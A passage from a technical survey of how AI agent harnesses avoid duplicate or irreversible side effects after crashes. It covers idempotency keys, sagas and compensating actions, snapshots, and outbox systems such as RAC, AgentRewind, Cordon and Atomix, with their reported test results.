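| Stripe, version 2 | 30 days |
| PayMongo's *Idempotent requests* | 24 hours |
| Elements' *Idempotent Requests* | 72 hours |

Suppose the harness crashes on Friday at 18:00 and an employee restarts it on Monday at 09:00, 63 hours later. Elements would still recognize the key, but PayMongo would treat the repeat as a new refund, and version 1 of Stripe's interface might too. Stripe tells developers that after 24 hours they should investigate what happened rather than retry with either the old key or a new one. An intent record should therefore include the time of the first dispatch and the provider's expiry period, so that a restarted harness can stop resending once the key expires.

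Lee and colleagues rejected fixed expiry times for RIFL because a client that loses its connection for longer than the period could repeat an operation without anyone noticing. In RIFL, each client has a lease, a time-limited registration that it must keep renewing. The server deletes a client's completion records only after the client confirms that it received the results or its lease expires. If the client returns after its lease expires, it gets an error and the operation doesn't run again.

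### Why agents lose the key

RIFL prevents duplicates only while the client keeps its own state. If a client crashes and loses the identifier, the server can't connect the new request to the old one. An ordinary program can solve this by saving the identifier before it sends the request. Stripe's libraries can create idempotency keys for automatic retries, but Stripe tells developers to create and save their own if a retry might follow a restart.

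An agent can break idempotency keys even when the provider's duplicate check works. After a restart, the model may write the request again and reword a description, round a number or add a field. If the model also chooses the key, it may choose a new one.

In the ACRFence test by Zheng and colleagues, the agent paid twice in all ten restored runs and in none of the ten others. The restored agent had no record of its old reference number, so it generated a new one. A provider's duplicate check can't catch the second payment when the number changes. The test used one model and a simulated bank, so it doesn't show how often real agents pay twice.

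Zheng and colleagues also found reports of similar problems in all 12 agent frameworks they checked, which are toolkits and applications for building or running agents. They concluded that none of the frameworks ensures that a tool call takes effect exactly once. The table groups the frameworks by main problem, with the number of reports in brackets.

| Main problem | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| A tool, a step or a whole run executes twice | LangGraph (8 or more), CrewAI (5), Claude Code (5), AutoGen (3), OpenAI Agents (3), LiveKit (2), Vercel AI (1) |
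| The same charge, code commit or incoming message goes through more than once | OpenClaw (6), n8n (3), OpenHands (1) |
| Rewinding leaves outside changes in place or affects other agents' work | Google ADK (4), Cursor (4) |

These counts partly reflect how many people use each framework and report problems, so they don't show which is safest. Some of the reports also don't involve a model rewriting its request. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested five frameworks with scripted programs and no language model. After a crash, LangGraph repeated work it had already recorded. CrewAI repeated completed steps, contrary to its documentation.

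Agents are much better at reusing a key while they can still see it. In Li's tests, agents could see their earlier requests, unlike the restored agent in the ACRFence test, and they included a key in 98% of runs in which the service accepted one and something went wrong. They retried late requests with the original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. In 56 other cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these led to a duplicate. Twice, the agent made a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries caused a duplicate.

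Even then, some models choose the wrong key. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave three OpenAI models a timed-out request, its valid key and, in some versions, a second key that didn't belong to the request. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the second key a "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when the prompt called it an "Alternative key string". GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose correctly every time. The study covered only four simulated tasks, and the models ran with reasoning turned off. The harness can avoid the problem by not asking the model to choose. Li recommends that the harness keep one key for each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies.

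### Three ways to form a key

A harness can form the key from the request's contents, from the step's position in the task, or from an identity that it saves in the intent record. A good key has to allow both refunds in the earlier example of two late parcels, where two identical refunds of 20 euros are correct. It also has to prevent a duplicate when the harness crashes after sending the 120-euro refund and the restarted model changes the reason from "account closed" to "customer closed account".

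| Source of the key | Two refunds of 20 euros | One refund, reworded after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the whole request | The customer gets only one | The customer may be paid twice |
| Hash of selected fields | The customer gets only one | Paid once, if the reason isn't among the fields |
| Position in the task | Both paid | Paid once, if the position hasn't changed |
| Identity saved in the intent record | Both paid | Paid once, if the harness finds the right record |

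A hash is a short code calculated from data, and the same data always gives the same code. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends making the key by hashing the workflow's identifier, the type of task and the contents of the request. It warns against creating a random identifier when retrying, because the retry then has a different key. This advice works for a program that resends exactly the same request. But if one workflow handles both parcels, the two refunds have the same hash and the provider treats the second as a repeat. The reworded refund has a new hash, so the provider may pay it again.

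*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) hashes only the fields that a tool's developer selects. The developer could leave out the reason, so that rewording it wouldn't change the key, but refunds for two different parcels could still get the same key. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues instead include the time in the hash, rounded to a fixed interval. With one-hour intervals, two parcel refunds an hour or more apart would get different keys. However, a refund sent at 14:59 and retried at 15:01 would also get different keys, and the customer might be paid twice.

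With position-based keys, the harness numbers the steps of a task and builds each key from the task's identifier, the step number and the tool's name. The two parcel refunds are separate steps, so they get separate keys. The reworded refund keeps its key if it's still the same step. Stripe would then return an error because the contents have changed, which prevents a second payment, and the harness can look up the first.

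This method relies on the model following the same plan after a restart. If it checks the account balance first this time, the refund might become step 2 instead of step 1 and get a new key. The tianpan.co post also warns that an agent can decide on the same action at two different points in its plan. It suggests comparing each proposed call with recent ones and asking for confirmation if they are very similar. The two parcel refunds would also trigger a confirmation request, so the comparison is better as an extra check than as a replacement for keys.

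The harness chooses an idempotency key when it first prepares an operation, saves it in the intent record, and reuses it for every attempt, so the key doesn't depend on the agent's wording or plan. AWS's tools for resuming interrupted programs support this by letting a program generate a random key once and saving the result of that step. After a crash, the harness resends the saved request with the same key.

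A random key doesn't help the harness decide whether a refund that the model proposes again as if it were new belongs to an existing record. Stripe also allows keys based on something the company already tracks, such as a shopping cart's identifier. A refund tool could require the agent to name the parcel, and the harness could use `parcel-551-refund` and `parcel-552-refund` as keys. A second proposal to refund parcel 551 would lead to the existing record, however the model worded it. This is the best of the three methods for payments, because the company usually knows what it owes and why.

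### Replay or fork

Some repeated actions are intentional. An employee might rewind an agent to try another approach, or decide that parcel 551 deserves a second refund. The harness then has to distinguish a repeat of the old call from a separate action.

Khan proved that no system can always tell an accidental repeat from a deliberate new attempt if the request contains nothing to mark the difference. In the proof, two identical requests, one of each kind, reach the same system in the same state. The system has the same information both times, so it can't reliably ignore the repeat and carry out the new attempt. If it guessed at random, it would still be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases. A model that compares the requests more carefully has the same problem.

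ACRFence, as Zheng and colleagues proposed it in March 2026, would place a program between the agent and its tools to log the effect of every irreversible call. After a restore, a language model would compare each new call with the log. It would ignore fields that normally change between runs, such as reference numbers and times, and focus on those that express the intention, such as the amount and the recipient. The program would then do one of two things:

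- **Replay:** if the new call means the same as a logged one, return the saved response without running the call again.
- **Fork:** if it means something different, block the call, show the agent the earlier entry, and require it to start an explicit new branch before continuing.

If the restored agent proposed the 120-euro refund with a new reference number, ACRFence would return the original refund's result. If the agent proposed 100 euros instead, it would have to start a new branch. Starting a branch wouldn't reverse the first refund, so the customer could end up with 220 euros. The new branch therefore needs a record of the earlier payment.

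The case of the two parcels is harder. Suppose the agent refunds the first parcel, crashes, and after the restore proposes both refunds. ACRFence should replay the first and run the second, but both have the same amount and recipient. If one logged refund can answer more than one new call, the program might replay it for both, and the customer would lose 20 euros. Zheng and colleagues tested the failure but hadn't implemented the remedy, and they acknowledge that the model comparing the calls could make mistakes.

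Later systems have implemented parts of the idea, mostly without a language model to judge similarity. Zhang's Agent libOS keeps its records of external effects when it restores an agent, and an explicit fork discards actions the model had proposed but not carried out. Li describes AgentRewind, which restores the agent's memory and files but answers repeated external calls from its log.

Khan's tool, REMIT, identifies each attempt to resume by its checkpoint and a number. Repeating an attempt with the same number returns the earlier answer, while using a new number starts a new branch. Khan points out that a new branch can legitimately repeat the action, so a company that never wants a second payment still needs an idempotency key at the payment provider.

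Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, record which action each call refers to instead of comparing calls. In their example, an agent gets approval to buy a laptop, then restores a checkpoint from before the approval to compare another supplier. When it asks for approval again, the system matches both requests to the same purchase and reuses the first approval. The paper proves that the tool's name and the text of the call aren't enough to make this match. It also provides a working checker, tested on several kinds of fork, restore and merge. Each call needs a registered place in the workflow, so the method suits a fixed procedure, such as closing an account, better than an agent that invents its steps as it goes.

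*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which reviews ACRFence and several later systems, notes that they all depend on how the provider handles effects that have already gone out. If the harness dies after the payment company issues a refund but before the reply arrives, ACRFence would have no saved response to replay. Resending the request with its original key would settle the refund, provided the key hasn't expired. The harness can't use this method for the confirmation email if the email service doesn't accept keys.

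## How can steps that have already taken effect be undone?

Even when it is clear exactly which steps of a task took effect, the harness may be unable to finish the rest. If the refund has gone through and the storage service then rejects the request to delete the files, the company has refunded a customer whose account is still open. A database could roll back its own changes, but the company can't roll back a change to the customer's bank account. The standard method for such cases is the saga, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987 for database work that runs too long to fit in one transaction.

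### Backward and forward recovery

A saga splits a long task into steps, T1 to Tn, and pairs each step with a compensating action, C1 to Cn. Each step is a small transaction that either happens completely or not at all. Other people can see its effects as soon as it finishes, even though a later step may still fail.

If step Tj fails, backward recovery runs the compensating actions of the finished steps in reverse order, from Cj−1 down to C1. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) gives the example of a trip with five bookings: a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the saga cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the first flight. Reverse order is the safe default because later steps may rely on earlier ones. Microsoft's developer guide *Compensating Transaction pattern* allows exceptions, such as running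 independent compensations in parallel.

Forward recovery repeats the failed step and carries on. AWS describes it as an option when the underlying infrastructure caused the failure. Backward recovery suits failures that a retry can't fix, such as a full hotel, but even then it may not be best. In an example from Microsoft's guide, a customer has booked three flights but can't get a room at the chosen hotel. Booking a room elsewhere is better than canceling the flights, and the guide leaves the decision to the customer.

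Agents' tools don't always meet the condition that a step happens completely or not at all. The deletion tool sends 5,000 requests and can stop after 3,200. A harness that starts with the previous step's compensation would then overlook the effects of the failed step itself. Treating each file or batch as a separate step avoids this.

### Why compensating isn't undoing

By the time a saga compensates for a step, other people may have changed the result or acted on it. Microsoft therefore warns against simply restoring the original state. Waghmare and Sufi's harness did that and erased a colleague's paragraph.

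Suppose a customer has 100 euros of store credit and an agent adds 50 by mistake. The customer spends 30 before anyone notices, which leaves 120. Subtracting 50 gives the correct balance of 70, whereas restoring the saved balance of 100 would make the customer's purchase free. If the customer had spent 120 euros instead, subtracting 50 would leave −20, and the company would need a rule about who bears the loss, which a general-purpose harness can't work out from the log.

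### Where to put the point of no return

Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern* groups the steps of a saga by how recovery can handle them. A compensable step can be offset by another action. After the pivot step, the saga can no longer be rolled back and has to finish. The steps that follow the pivot are retryable, so the harness can repeat them until they succeed.

In the account example, the refund is compensable, but only weakly, because the company can ask for the 120 euros back but can't make the customer return them. The deletion can't be compensated because there is no backup, so it is the pivot. The email can't be compensated either, but the harness can safely repeat it. It has to come last because it tells the customer that the account is closed. The best order is therefore refund, deletion, email.

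| What goes wrong | What has already happened | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|
| The payment company rejects the refund | Nothing | Stops and leaves the account open |
| The storage service refuses to delete any file | Refund paid | Tries again later; if the company gives up on closing the account, asks for the 120 euros back |
| The deletion stops partway | Refund paid; 3,200 files gone | Deletes the other 1,800 |
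| The email service rejects the message | Refund paid; all files gone | Sends the email again, or asks an employee to contact the customer |

The table assumes that the harness has already settled any unknown outcome.

Compensation appears in only one row. The saga can't be undone once it has deleted the first file, so it has to finish a partial deletion. Reclaiming the refund at that stage would leave the customer without the money and with some files missing.

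Running the steps in another order is worse. If the deletion ran first and the payment provider then rejected the refund, the files would be gone and the company would still owe 120 euros. If the email went first, the customer could read that the account was closed when neither the refund nor the deletion had happened. Steps that an outside party might refuse belong before the pivot, and so do checks. Microsoft advises developers to schedule irreversible steps only after every critical check has succeeded. If the company might have a legal duty to keep some of the files, the harness should check that before it sends the refund.

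Putting the steps in a good order reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. Trofimov and Novikov point out that a program can't make irreversible changes at two separate services as an all-or-nothing unit unless the services cooperate, for example by preparing an action and waiting for a final signal. If the refund goes through and the storage service then fails permanently, the company has to either mark an incomplete closure as finished or leave the account open with the refund already issued.

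### What the log needs for each compensation

The intent record for the refund has a field for the compensating action, but a harness needs more than the action's name to run it. The table compares what it would need to undo the refund and to undo a hotel booking with free cancellation until 18:00.

| What to save | Refund | Hotel booking |
|---|---|---|
| Compensating action | Ask the customer to return the money | Cancel the booking |
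| Its inputs | The amount and the customer's email address | The booking number |
| Conditions | The customer has to agree | Free until 18:00, then for a fee |
| Steps that rely on this one | The confirmation email | The train to the next city |

The email address has to be in the log because closing the account may delete the company's other copy. The booking number doesn't exist until the hotel replies, so the intent record can only state where it will come from, and the outcome record has to supply it. If the harness crashes before saving the reply, the next process has to find the booking before cancelling it. This lookup is much easier if the hotel stores an idempotency key or reference number with the booking.

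In the implementation Microsoft describes, the program coordinating the task saves the details of the compensation as each step succeeds. A crash just after a step could therefore leave a booking with no instructions for canceling it. A harness avoids this gap if it puts the compensation in the intent record, which it writes before the step runs.

Like any other cleanup step, each compensation needs its own intent record so that the harness doesn't run it twice after a second crash. The record needs its own idempotency key and a link to the operation that the compensation offsets. Without the link, a later process might find the record of the mistaken 50 euros of store credit but miss the one showing that the company took the credit back.

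Microsoft also recommends saving a compensation's progress so it can resume where it stopped, and alerting a person if repeated attempts fail.

### Letting the model plan the compensations

Nobody knows an agent's steps in advance, so Chang and Geng's system, SagaLLM, uses language models to do much of the work that a developer does for a conventional saga. A model drafts a plan, such as one for the trip to Germany, and once the user approves it, the system turns it into a saga with a compensating action for every booking.

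For each operation, SagaLLM stores the inputs and outputs, the model's reasoning, the compensating action and whatever that action requires. It also stores a graph of which operations depend on which others, and under what conditions, so that a failure triggers only the necessary compensations. Separate agents check the results, and they receive only a small amount of text because models tend to lose track of earlier constraints in long conversations.

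In March 2025, Chang and Geng compared SagaLLM with four models working alone (Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1) on four problems from REALM-Bench, their own set of planning tasks. Two problems require a schedule, and the other two add a disruption partway through. In one of the latter, friends are traveling to a wedding when an accident at 13:00 triples all travel times to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's new schedule had a driver, Pat, setting off for the airport just after 13:00, although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40 under the original schedule. To prevent new plans from rewriting past events like this, SagaLLM keeps a log of completed actions that later planning can't change.

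The SagaLLM evaluation provides little evidence about compensation, because revising a schedule doesn't test whether a system can cancel a booking that has gone through. It also covers only individual schedules and reports no success rates. Chang and Geng conclude that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, yet they also describe o1's schedule as feasible.

### Compensating from a log

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) raises three objections to SagaLLM. SagaLLM replans when something unexpected happens, which can lead to an expensive loop. It relies on a model to write the plan's code, find each compensating action and work out that action's inputs, and the model can get any of these wrong. It also can't recover agents that run ordinary fixed code or a mix of fixed code and prompts.

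Their alternative, RAC, attaches to an existing agent and follows what it actually does:

1. Before each tool call, RAC adds an entry marked "pending" to a durable log. It later changes the mark to "completed" or "failed".
2. If a call fails and the error looks temporary, RAC tries the call again.
3. If that doesn't help, it asks a model for an alternative tool.
4. If that fails too, RAC uses the log to work out the order of the earlier calls and compensates for them, latest first.
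5. It adds a summary of the recovery to the agent's context, and the agent continues from there.

Suppose an agent is changing a reservation by moving the flight, then the hotel, and then charging a fee. If the hotel can't make the change, RAC moves the flight back without the model having to organize the recovery. It also notifies the agent, which can then decide not to charge the fee.

RAC uses the developer's settings or a tool's own description to find which other tool reverses it. Perera and colleagues propose a new Model Context Protocol (MCP) annotation for these descriptions, which would let the publisher of a flight-booking tool name the matching cancellation tool. If neither source identifies a reversing tool, RAC queries a model.

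### Comparing RAC with SagaLLM

Perera and colleagues compared four systems, mostly running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash: a plain agent, the same agent with instructions to recover from failures, SagaLLM, and the plain agent with RAC attached. They repeated each problem three times.

On simulated customer service tasks, RAC and SagaLLM had nearly the same success rates, and both did better than the plain agent.

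| Customer service tasks | Plain agent | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Shop | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Telecom | 45% | 100% | 99% |

A run also counted as a success if the agent handed the customer to a person without leaving side effects. In the telecom tasks, RAC finished the job itself in 99% of runs, compared with 2% for SagaLLM and 1% for the plain agent. RAC used about 176,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per task, compared with 100,000 for SagaLLM.

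The next test used five REALM-Bench problems whose descriptions mention every possible failure. Nearly all runs succeeded, and the systems differed mainly in how many tokens and how much time they used. On the wedding problem without the accident, SagaLLM used 250,000 tokens and took almost eleven minutes, while RAC used 10,000 tokens and took 15 seconds. But the plain agent used about as few tokens and as little time as RAC, so the difference comes from SagaLLM's planning rather than a benefit from RAC's log.

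The most relevant test has three new problems with failures that the description doesn't mention. Two involve scheduling jobs on machines that break down. In the third, the agent books flights for three people, but the last booking always fails, so the agent has to cancel the first two.

| Problem | Plain agent | Agent told to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
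| Machines break down permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The third flight booking fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

SagaLLM reached the limit on tokens or planning rounds in most of its failed runs. With both limits removed for the permanent breakdown, it planned ten times and used five million tokens before giving up.

These results favor RAC, but three runs per problem are too few to measure a success rate. SagaLLM's published code failed to run, and its developers didn't reply to a request for help. Perera and colleagues repaired the code by following the SagaLLM paper, so their version may perform differently from the original.

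With GPT-5.4, a more capable model, the plain agent handled the permanent breakdown in all three runs, as RAC did. On the flight problem, every system failed every time, including RAC, which had succeeded twice with the weaker model. Perera and colleagues suspect that the model made things up. The flight problem is the one that most clearly requires rolling back several finished steps, so the evidence that RAC can do this reliably is weak.

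One objection to SagaLLM also applies to RAC, because in most of these tests RAC relied on a model to find the compensating actions and their inputs. A version with hand-written pairs did equally well on the machine problems, but the researchers report no result for it on the flights, where a result would have been most informative.

### Gaps in RAC's recovery

If RAC finds no compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. In the account example, nothing reverses the deletion, so if it stopped after 3,200 files, RAC could ask the customer to return the refund and report a complete rollback even though the files were still gone. Perera and colleagues argue that a tool that prints text has no "unprint" either, and that stopping with an error each time would interrupt harmless work. A harness can avoid both false rollback reports and needless interruptions by recording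 whether a tool without a compensating action changes nothing, makes changes that nobody can reverse, or has not been classified yet. It should ask a person about the last two.

The published rollback procedure also has two weaknesses. It writes no entry before running a compensation and marks the call as compensated only afterward, so a crash in between could lead the next rollback to compensate twice. If one compensation fails, the procedure stops and reports the error, which leaves all the earlier steps in place.

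Trofimov and Novikov add that RAC doesn't use idempotency keys, so a retry after a timeout may repeat a refund. Switching to another tool carries the same risk, as it did in Waghmare and Sufi's supplier test.

RAC always rolls back the whole task. Perera and colleagues argue that once retries and alternatives have failed, saving part of the work is unlikely to succeed. That may be reasonable for a trip that depends on every booking, but it makes less sense for three people on unrelated flights, where the other two might still want to travel if one booking fails.

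Few other systems offer better evidence. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep state between tasks. Only 27 (6%) offer any way to roll back decisions affected by that state, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information. None of the 27 reports how often recovery succeeds after the state becomes corrupted or what resources it requires. The counts are estimates, but the search specifically targeted work on rollback and related topics, so the low number is unlikely to come from looking in the wrong place. The survey's definition of rollback covers an agent's memory as well as its outside actions, so fewer than 27 may deal with compensation at an outside provider.

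### What compensation can't reach

Three of the anomalies in Trofimov and Novikov's catalog describe how a rollback can fall short even when the harness knows every outcome.

Uncompensated residue (A4) is an effect that survives after the agent abandons the task, because no compensation exists, nobody ran it, or it offset only part of the effect. In one example, an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 at the same time to save a few seconds. Both bookings succeed and together exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the customer loses 900 euros. If the agent had booked the hotel first, it could have seen that the flight would exceed the budget and canceled the hotel without losing the fare.

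In contaminated speculation (A6), work that the agent keeps depends on work that it undoes. Suppose an agent explores two plans in parallel. Under the first it reserves a meeting room, and under the second it sends invitations that name this room. The agent then chooses the second plan and drops the first, which releases the room. Every call and compensation has succeeded, but the guests have invitations to a room that is no longer reserved.

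To prevent this, the harness must record which steps depend on which others, as SagaLLM's graph does, and hold back the invitations until the reservation is final. The provider can also help by using a "semantic lock", which Microsoft recommends. This visible mark shows that an item is part of unfinished work, so it would signal that the second plan should not rely on the room. Of the six agent systems that Trofimov and Novikov compare, only Atomix tries to prevent this anomaly.

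Phantom compensation (A8) involves people or programs outside the harness's control. If an agent sends a supplier an offer, the supplier may order materials to fulfill it. Even if the company then successfully withdraws the offer, the supplier has still ordered the materials. Similarly, a customer who reads that their account is closed may delete their own copies of old invoices, and a later correction won't bring those back. The log may not show these reactions, because they aren't tool calls.

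None of the six systems controls these reactions. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the only general protection is to limit who can see an effect before it is final, and when they can see it. A negotiating agent can't always do this.

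## How can an irreversible action be delayed or made recoverable before it runs?

Compensation can't recover an erased file or unsend an email that the customer has read. After writing an intent record, a harness can save what the action will destroy before dispatching it, or hold the action back until the rest of the task is settled.

### Saving what the action will destroy

The harness could make the deletion in the account example reversible by saving a before-image of each of the 5,000 files or by taking a snapshot, which captures a whole folder or database at one moment. Snapshots are simpler, but restoring one also discards whatever other people have written since it was taken.

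With soft deletion, the harness marks the files as deleted, or moves them to a holding area, and erases them only after a fixed period such as 30 days. If the deletion stops after 3,200 files, the harness can restore them and leave the account open. The final erasure becomes a separate irreversible action, with its own date and intent record. Copies need an erasure date too, since a customer who closes an account may expect the data to disappear.

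*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a harness that makes copies automatically. The model runs in a process that can't access files, and a separate process checks and carries out the actions it proposes. Before that process overwrites or deletes a file or changes a configuration, a component called Chronicle saves the full contents, which a user can restore with a rollback command. By default, Chronicle keeps at most 100 snapshots, for up to 30 days. If it took one snapshot per file, it would keep copies of only 100 of the 5,000 files.

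Fokou's tests measured blocking rather than restoring. The default settings stopped 277 of 280 harmful actions fed directly to the checks. The other three were the deletion of a temporary file, a web request that sent data to an outside address, and a command that lists environment variables, which often include passwords. A snapshot could restore the file but couldn't undo a disclosure. Chronicle also depends on recognizing a destructive action in advance. The checks don't read the contents of scripts, so a script might delete files before Chronicle has copied them.

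### Restoring the files and the agent together

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests restoration with coding agents that can return to an earlier point when they get stuck. The system saves the agent's context and a version of its working folder at every model call and tool call. The agent chooses a point to return to and writes a note about what went wrong. The harness restores the files and context from that point and adds the note. It reads the results of earlier tool calls from its log instead of running them again, so it doesn't repeat earlier network requests.

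In one task, an agent had to repair a library for astronomical images while leaving six deliberately malformed test files unchanged. It ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six. An agent that carried on from there made new malformed files, but their contents didn't match the originals, so it failed the task. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the program ran, chose the right setting and succeeded.

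The table shows the share of 82 engineering tasks that agents completed, averaged over three runs.

| What happens after a failed attempt | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The agent carries on | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| The agent carries on, and another model reviews each action first | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| The agent starts again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

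These tasks suit rewinding because many involve ordinary operations that the tools can't undo, and an automatic checker told the agent which requirement it had failed. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, AgentRewind raised success only from 78.7% to 83.1%. With GPT-5.4 mini, its lead over starting again could be due to chance.

When the researchers restored the context but not the files, GPT-5.4's success rate fell to 43.9%, well below the rate for carrying on. The restored agent was working in a folder that still contained changes from the abandoned attempt. Without the note, the rate was 51.2%, which suggests that agents often repeat a mistake if they lose the record of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports similar evidence. In its sample of 95 failed runs, which a language model annotated, restoring the agent's state would have been enough in 35, but in 56 the fault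 was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

AgentRewind can't undo actions outside the working folder, such as sending an email or changing something at an outside service. Inside the folder, it leaves files that hold secrets as they are and doesn't save empty folders or most file permissions.

STRATUS, a system of agents that repair cloud services, has a dedicated undo agent that reverses changes. As Kang and colleagues describe it, STRATUS groups changes into small transactions, saves a checkpoint for each, and keeps a stack of the actions taken. Based on a severity score, STRATUS either keeps a transaction or has the undo agent reverse it. This can undo a repair that makes an outage worse, but a score based on a service's health might miss the loss of files that nobody is using yet. Kang and colleagues object that nobody can inspect the recovery path until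 the actions have run. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) includes this kind of rollback among several reliability practices for agents. The evidence for these practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments.

### Where to keep the copies

A copy is useful only if it survives whatever destroys the original. If the harness copies the 5,000 files to another folder in the same storage account, one outage can make both sets unavailable. The agent can also delete both sets with the same credentials, perhaps by accident if a cleanup command matches every folder with 8812 in its name.

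The company can reduce this risk by storing copies in a separate account, with a credential that lets the harness add files but not delete them. A scheduled job that the agent can't call would delete old copies. Chronicle's store is off limits to the agent. AgentRewind keeps its copies outside the working folder, which protects them from mistakes inside that folder but not necessarily from a shell command that acts outside it.

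Recovery records have the same weakness. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) includes a test of a harness that kept its session log in the same process as its tools. The harness lost every session in which the researchers caused a fault.

Copies also take time and space. If the 5,000 files average 2 MB, a full set needs 10 GB, which is cheap to keep for a month. Copying a database of several terabytes before each change would be impractical, so the harness should save only the rows it is about to change. Cordon, the transaction system from Chen and colleagues, copies the working folder before each command, so commands take longer to start in large folders, but it can undo changes quickly. In 15 trials with scripted failures, Cordon rolled back in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could continue its work every time. Git's restore command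 took 10.99 milliseconds and typically left 73 differences behind, and the agent could not continue in any trial.

### Holding actions in an outbox

The harness can't make a before-image of an email, but it can delay sending one. An outbox is a stored list of actions that the harness has prepared but not released. An outbox entry can also serve as the intent record, provided it contains the exact request and the condition for release.

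Cordon treats a whole task as one transaction. It applies file changes to a private copy of the working folder, which the agent can see but other programs can't. It records a deletion by adding a marker called a tombstone and leaves the real file in place. It puts messages and other outside actions in the outbox, with an idempotency key and a link to the earlier results that influenced them. At the end, Cordon checks everything together, then either applies the file changes and releases the messages or discards both.

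Cordon can catch problems that aren't visible in any single call. Suppose an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes the log and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step looks reasonable on its own, but Cordon can trace the message back to the log and block the message.

After a crash, unsent entries stay in the outbox. Cordon resends a dispatched entry only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete.

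Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows that each led to a harmful result, such as a leaked secret or a mass deletion. A plain agent caused the harm in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defenses stopped 14, missed 26, and detected the other five only afterward. Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon checks for, so this result probably overstates how well it would do elsewhere. Cordon didn't reduce success on two benchmarks of ordinary tasks. When every risky action was approved, the average task took 31.4 seconds, including the wait for approval, instead of 25.6. Cordon can't hold back effects it doesn't detect, such as those of an unsupported plugin.

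### Holding back only what can't be undone

Holding back every outside action is awkward if the agent needs a reply before it can continue. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, use a more selective approach, in which a developer labels each tool by how the system can handle its effects:

- **Reversible:** Atomix runs the action immediately and compensates for it if the task fails. A refundable hotel booking is an example.
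- **Bufferable:** Atomix holds back the change, such as a write to a local file, and gives the agent a provisional reply.
- **Irreversible:** Atomix holds the action, such as an email or a transfer, and tells the agent that it is in the queue.

If an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then writes a confirmation email, Atomix makes the three bookings immediately and holds the email. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the hotel and car bookings and discards the email.

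Atomix releases the email only after the harness has declared that it will add nothing more to the transaction, and after earlier transactions on the same bookings have finished. To check that they have finished, Atomix numbers transactions in order and keeps a marker for each resource, such as a hotel booking. The harness moves a marker to 7 only after every lower-numbered transaction that uses the resource has finished. Transaction 7 can finish only when the markers for everything it read or changed have reached at least 7. If a lower-numbered transaction changed something after transaction 7 read it, Atomix aborts transaction 7 because its plan may be out of date.

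Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on 500 emails that should never have gone out, for reasons such as a failed tool, a timeout or a plan the agent had abandoned.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga with compensating actions | 400 |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email tool labeled wrongly | 300 |

Every method sent all 500 valid emails, so Atomix didn't get its result by blocking everything. Two other methods that hold emails back also sent no invalid ones, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. The last row shows how much the results depend on the label.

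Holding emails back helps less with ordinary failures. On customer service tasks in which each call had a 30% chance of a fault, Atomix finished 17 of 30 cleanly, compared with 16 for restoring a checkpoint and replaying. Atomix is a prototype that runs in one process, and its developers don't claim that it prevents duplicates after every kind of crash. A company would need to keep the queue in durable storage.

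### Quotes, dry runs and holds

An outbox prevents what Trofimov and Novikov call premature externalization (A5), in which an action that may not survive takes effect before the task is settled. In their example, a company sends a job offer before the approval is complete, and then the approval is denied. Early release isn't always an error. Sagas depend on it, and Atomix allows it for reversible actions. With early release, a hotel can see a booking before the trip is settled and may turn another guest away. Mohammadi and colleagues accept this to work with existing providers without changing them.

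A provider can reduce the need for early action by offering a quote or a dry run, which shows the price or result without carrying out the action. The agent that overspent its travel budget could have added up both prices before booking anything. Prices can change between the quote and the booking, so the booking request should include a maximum price if the provider supports one.

A hold also reserves the item until a stated time, and the harness confirms the hold if the task goes ahead. If the harness crashes, the hold expires on its own. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no hint for quotes or holds, so the developer has to look for them in the tool's description or inputs.

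### Why several actions can't be released together

The harness can hold the refund, the deletion and the email in an outbox until every check has passed, but it still has to release them one at a time. If one is rejected after another has gone through, the account can be left half closed.

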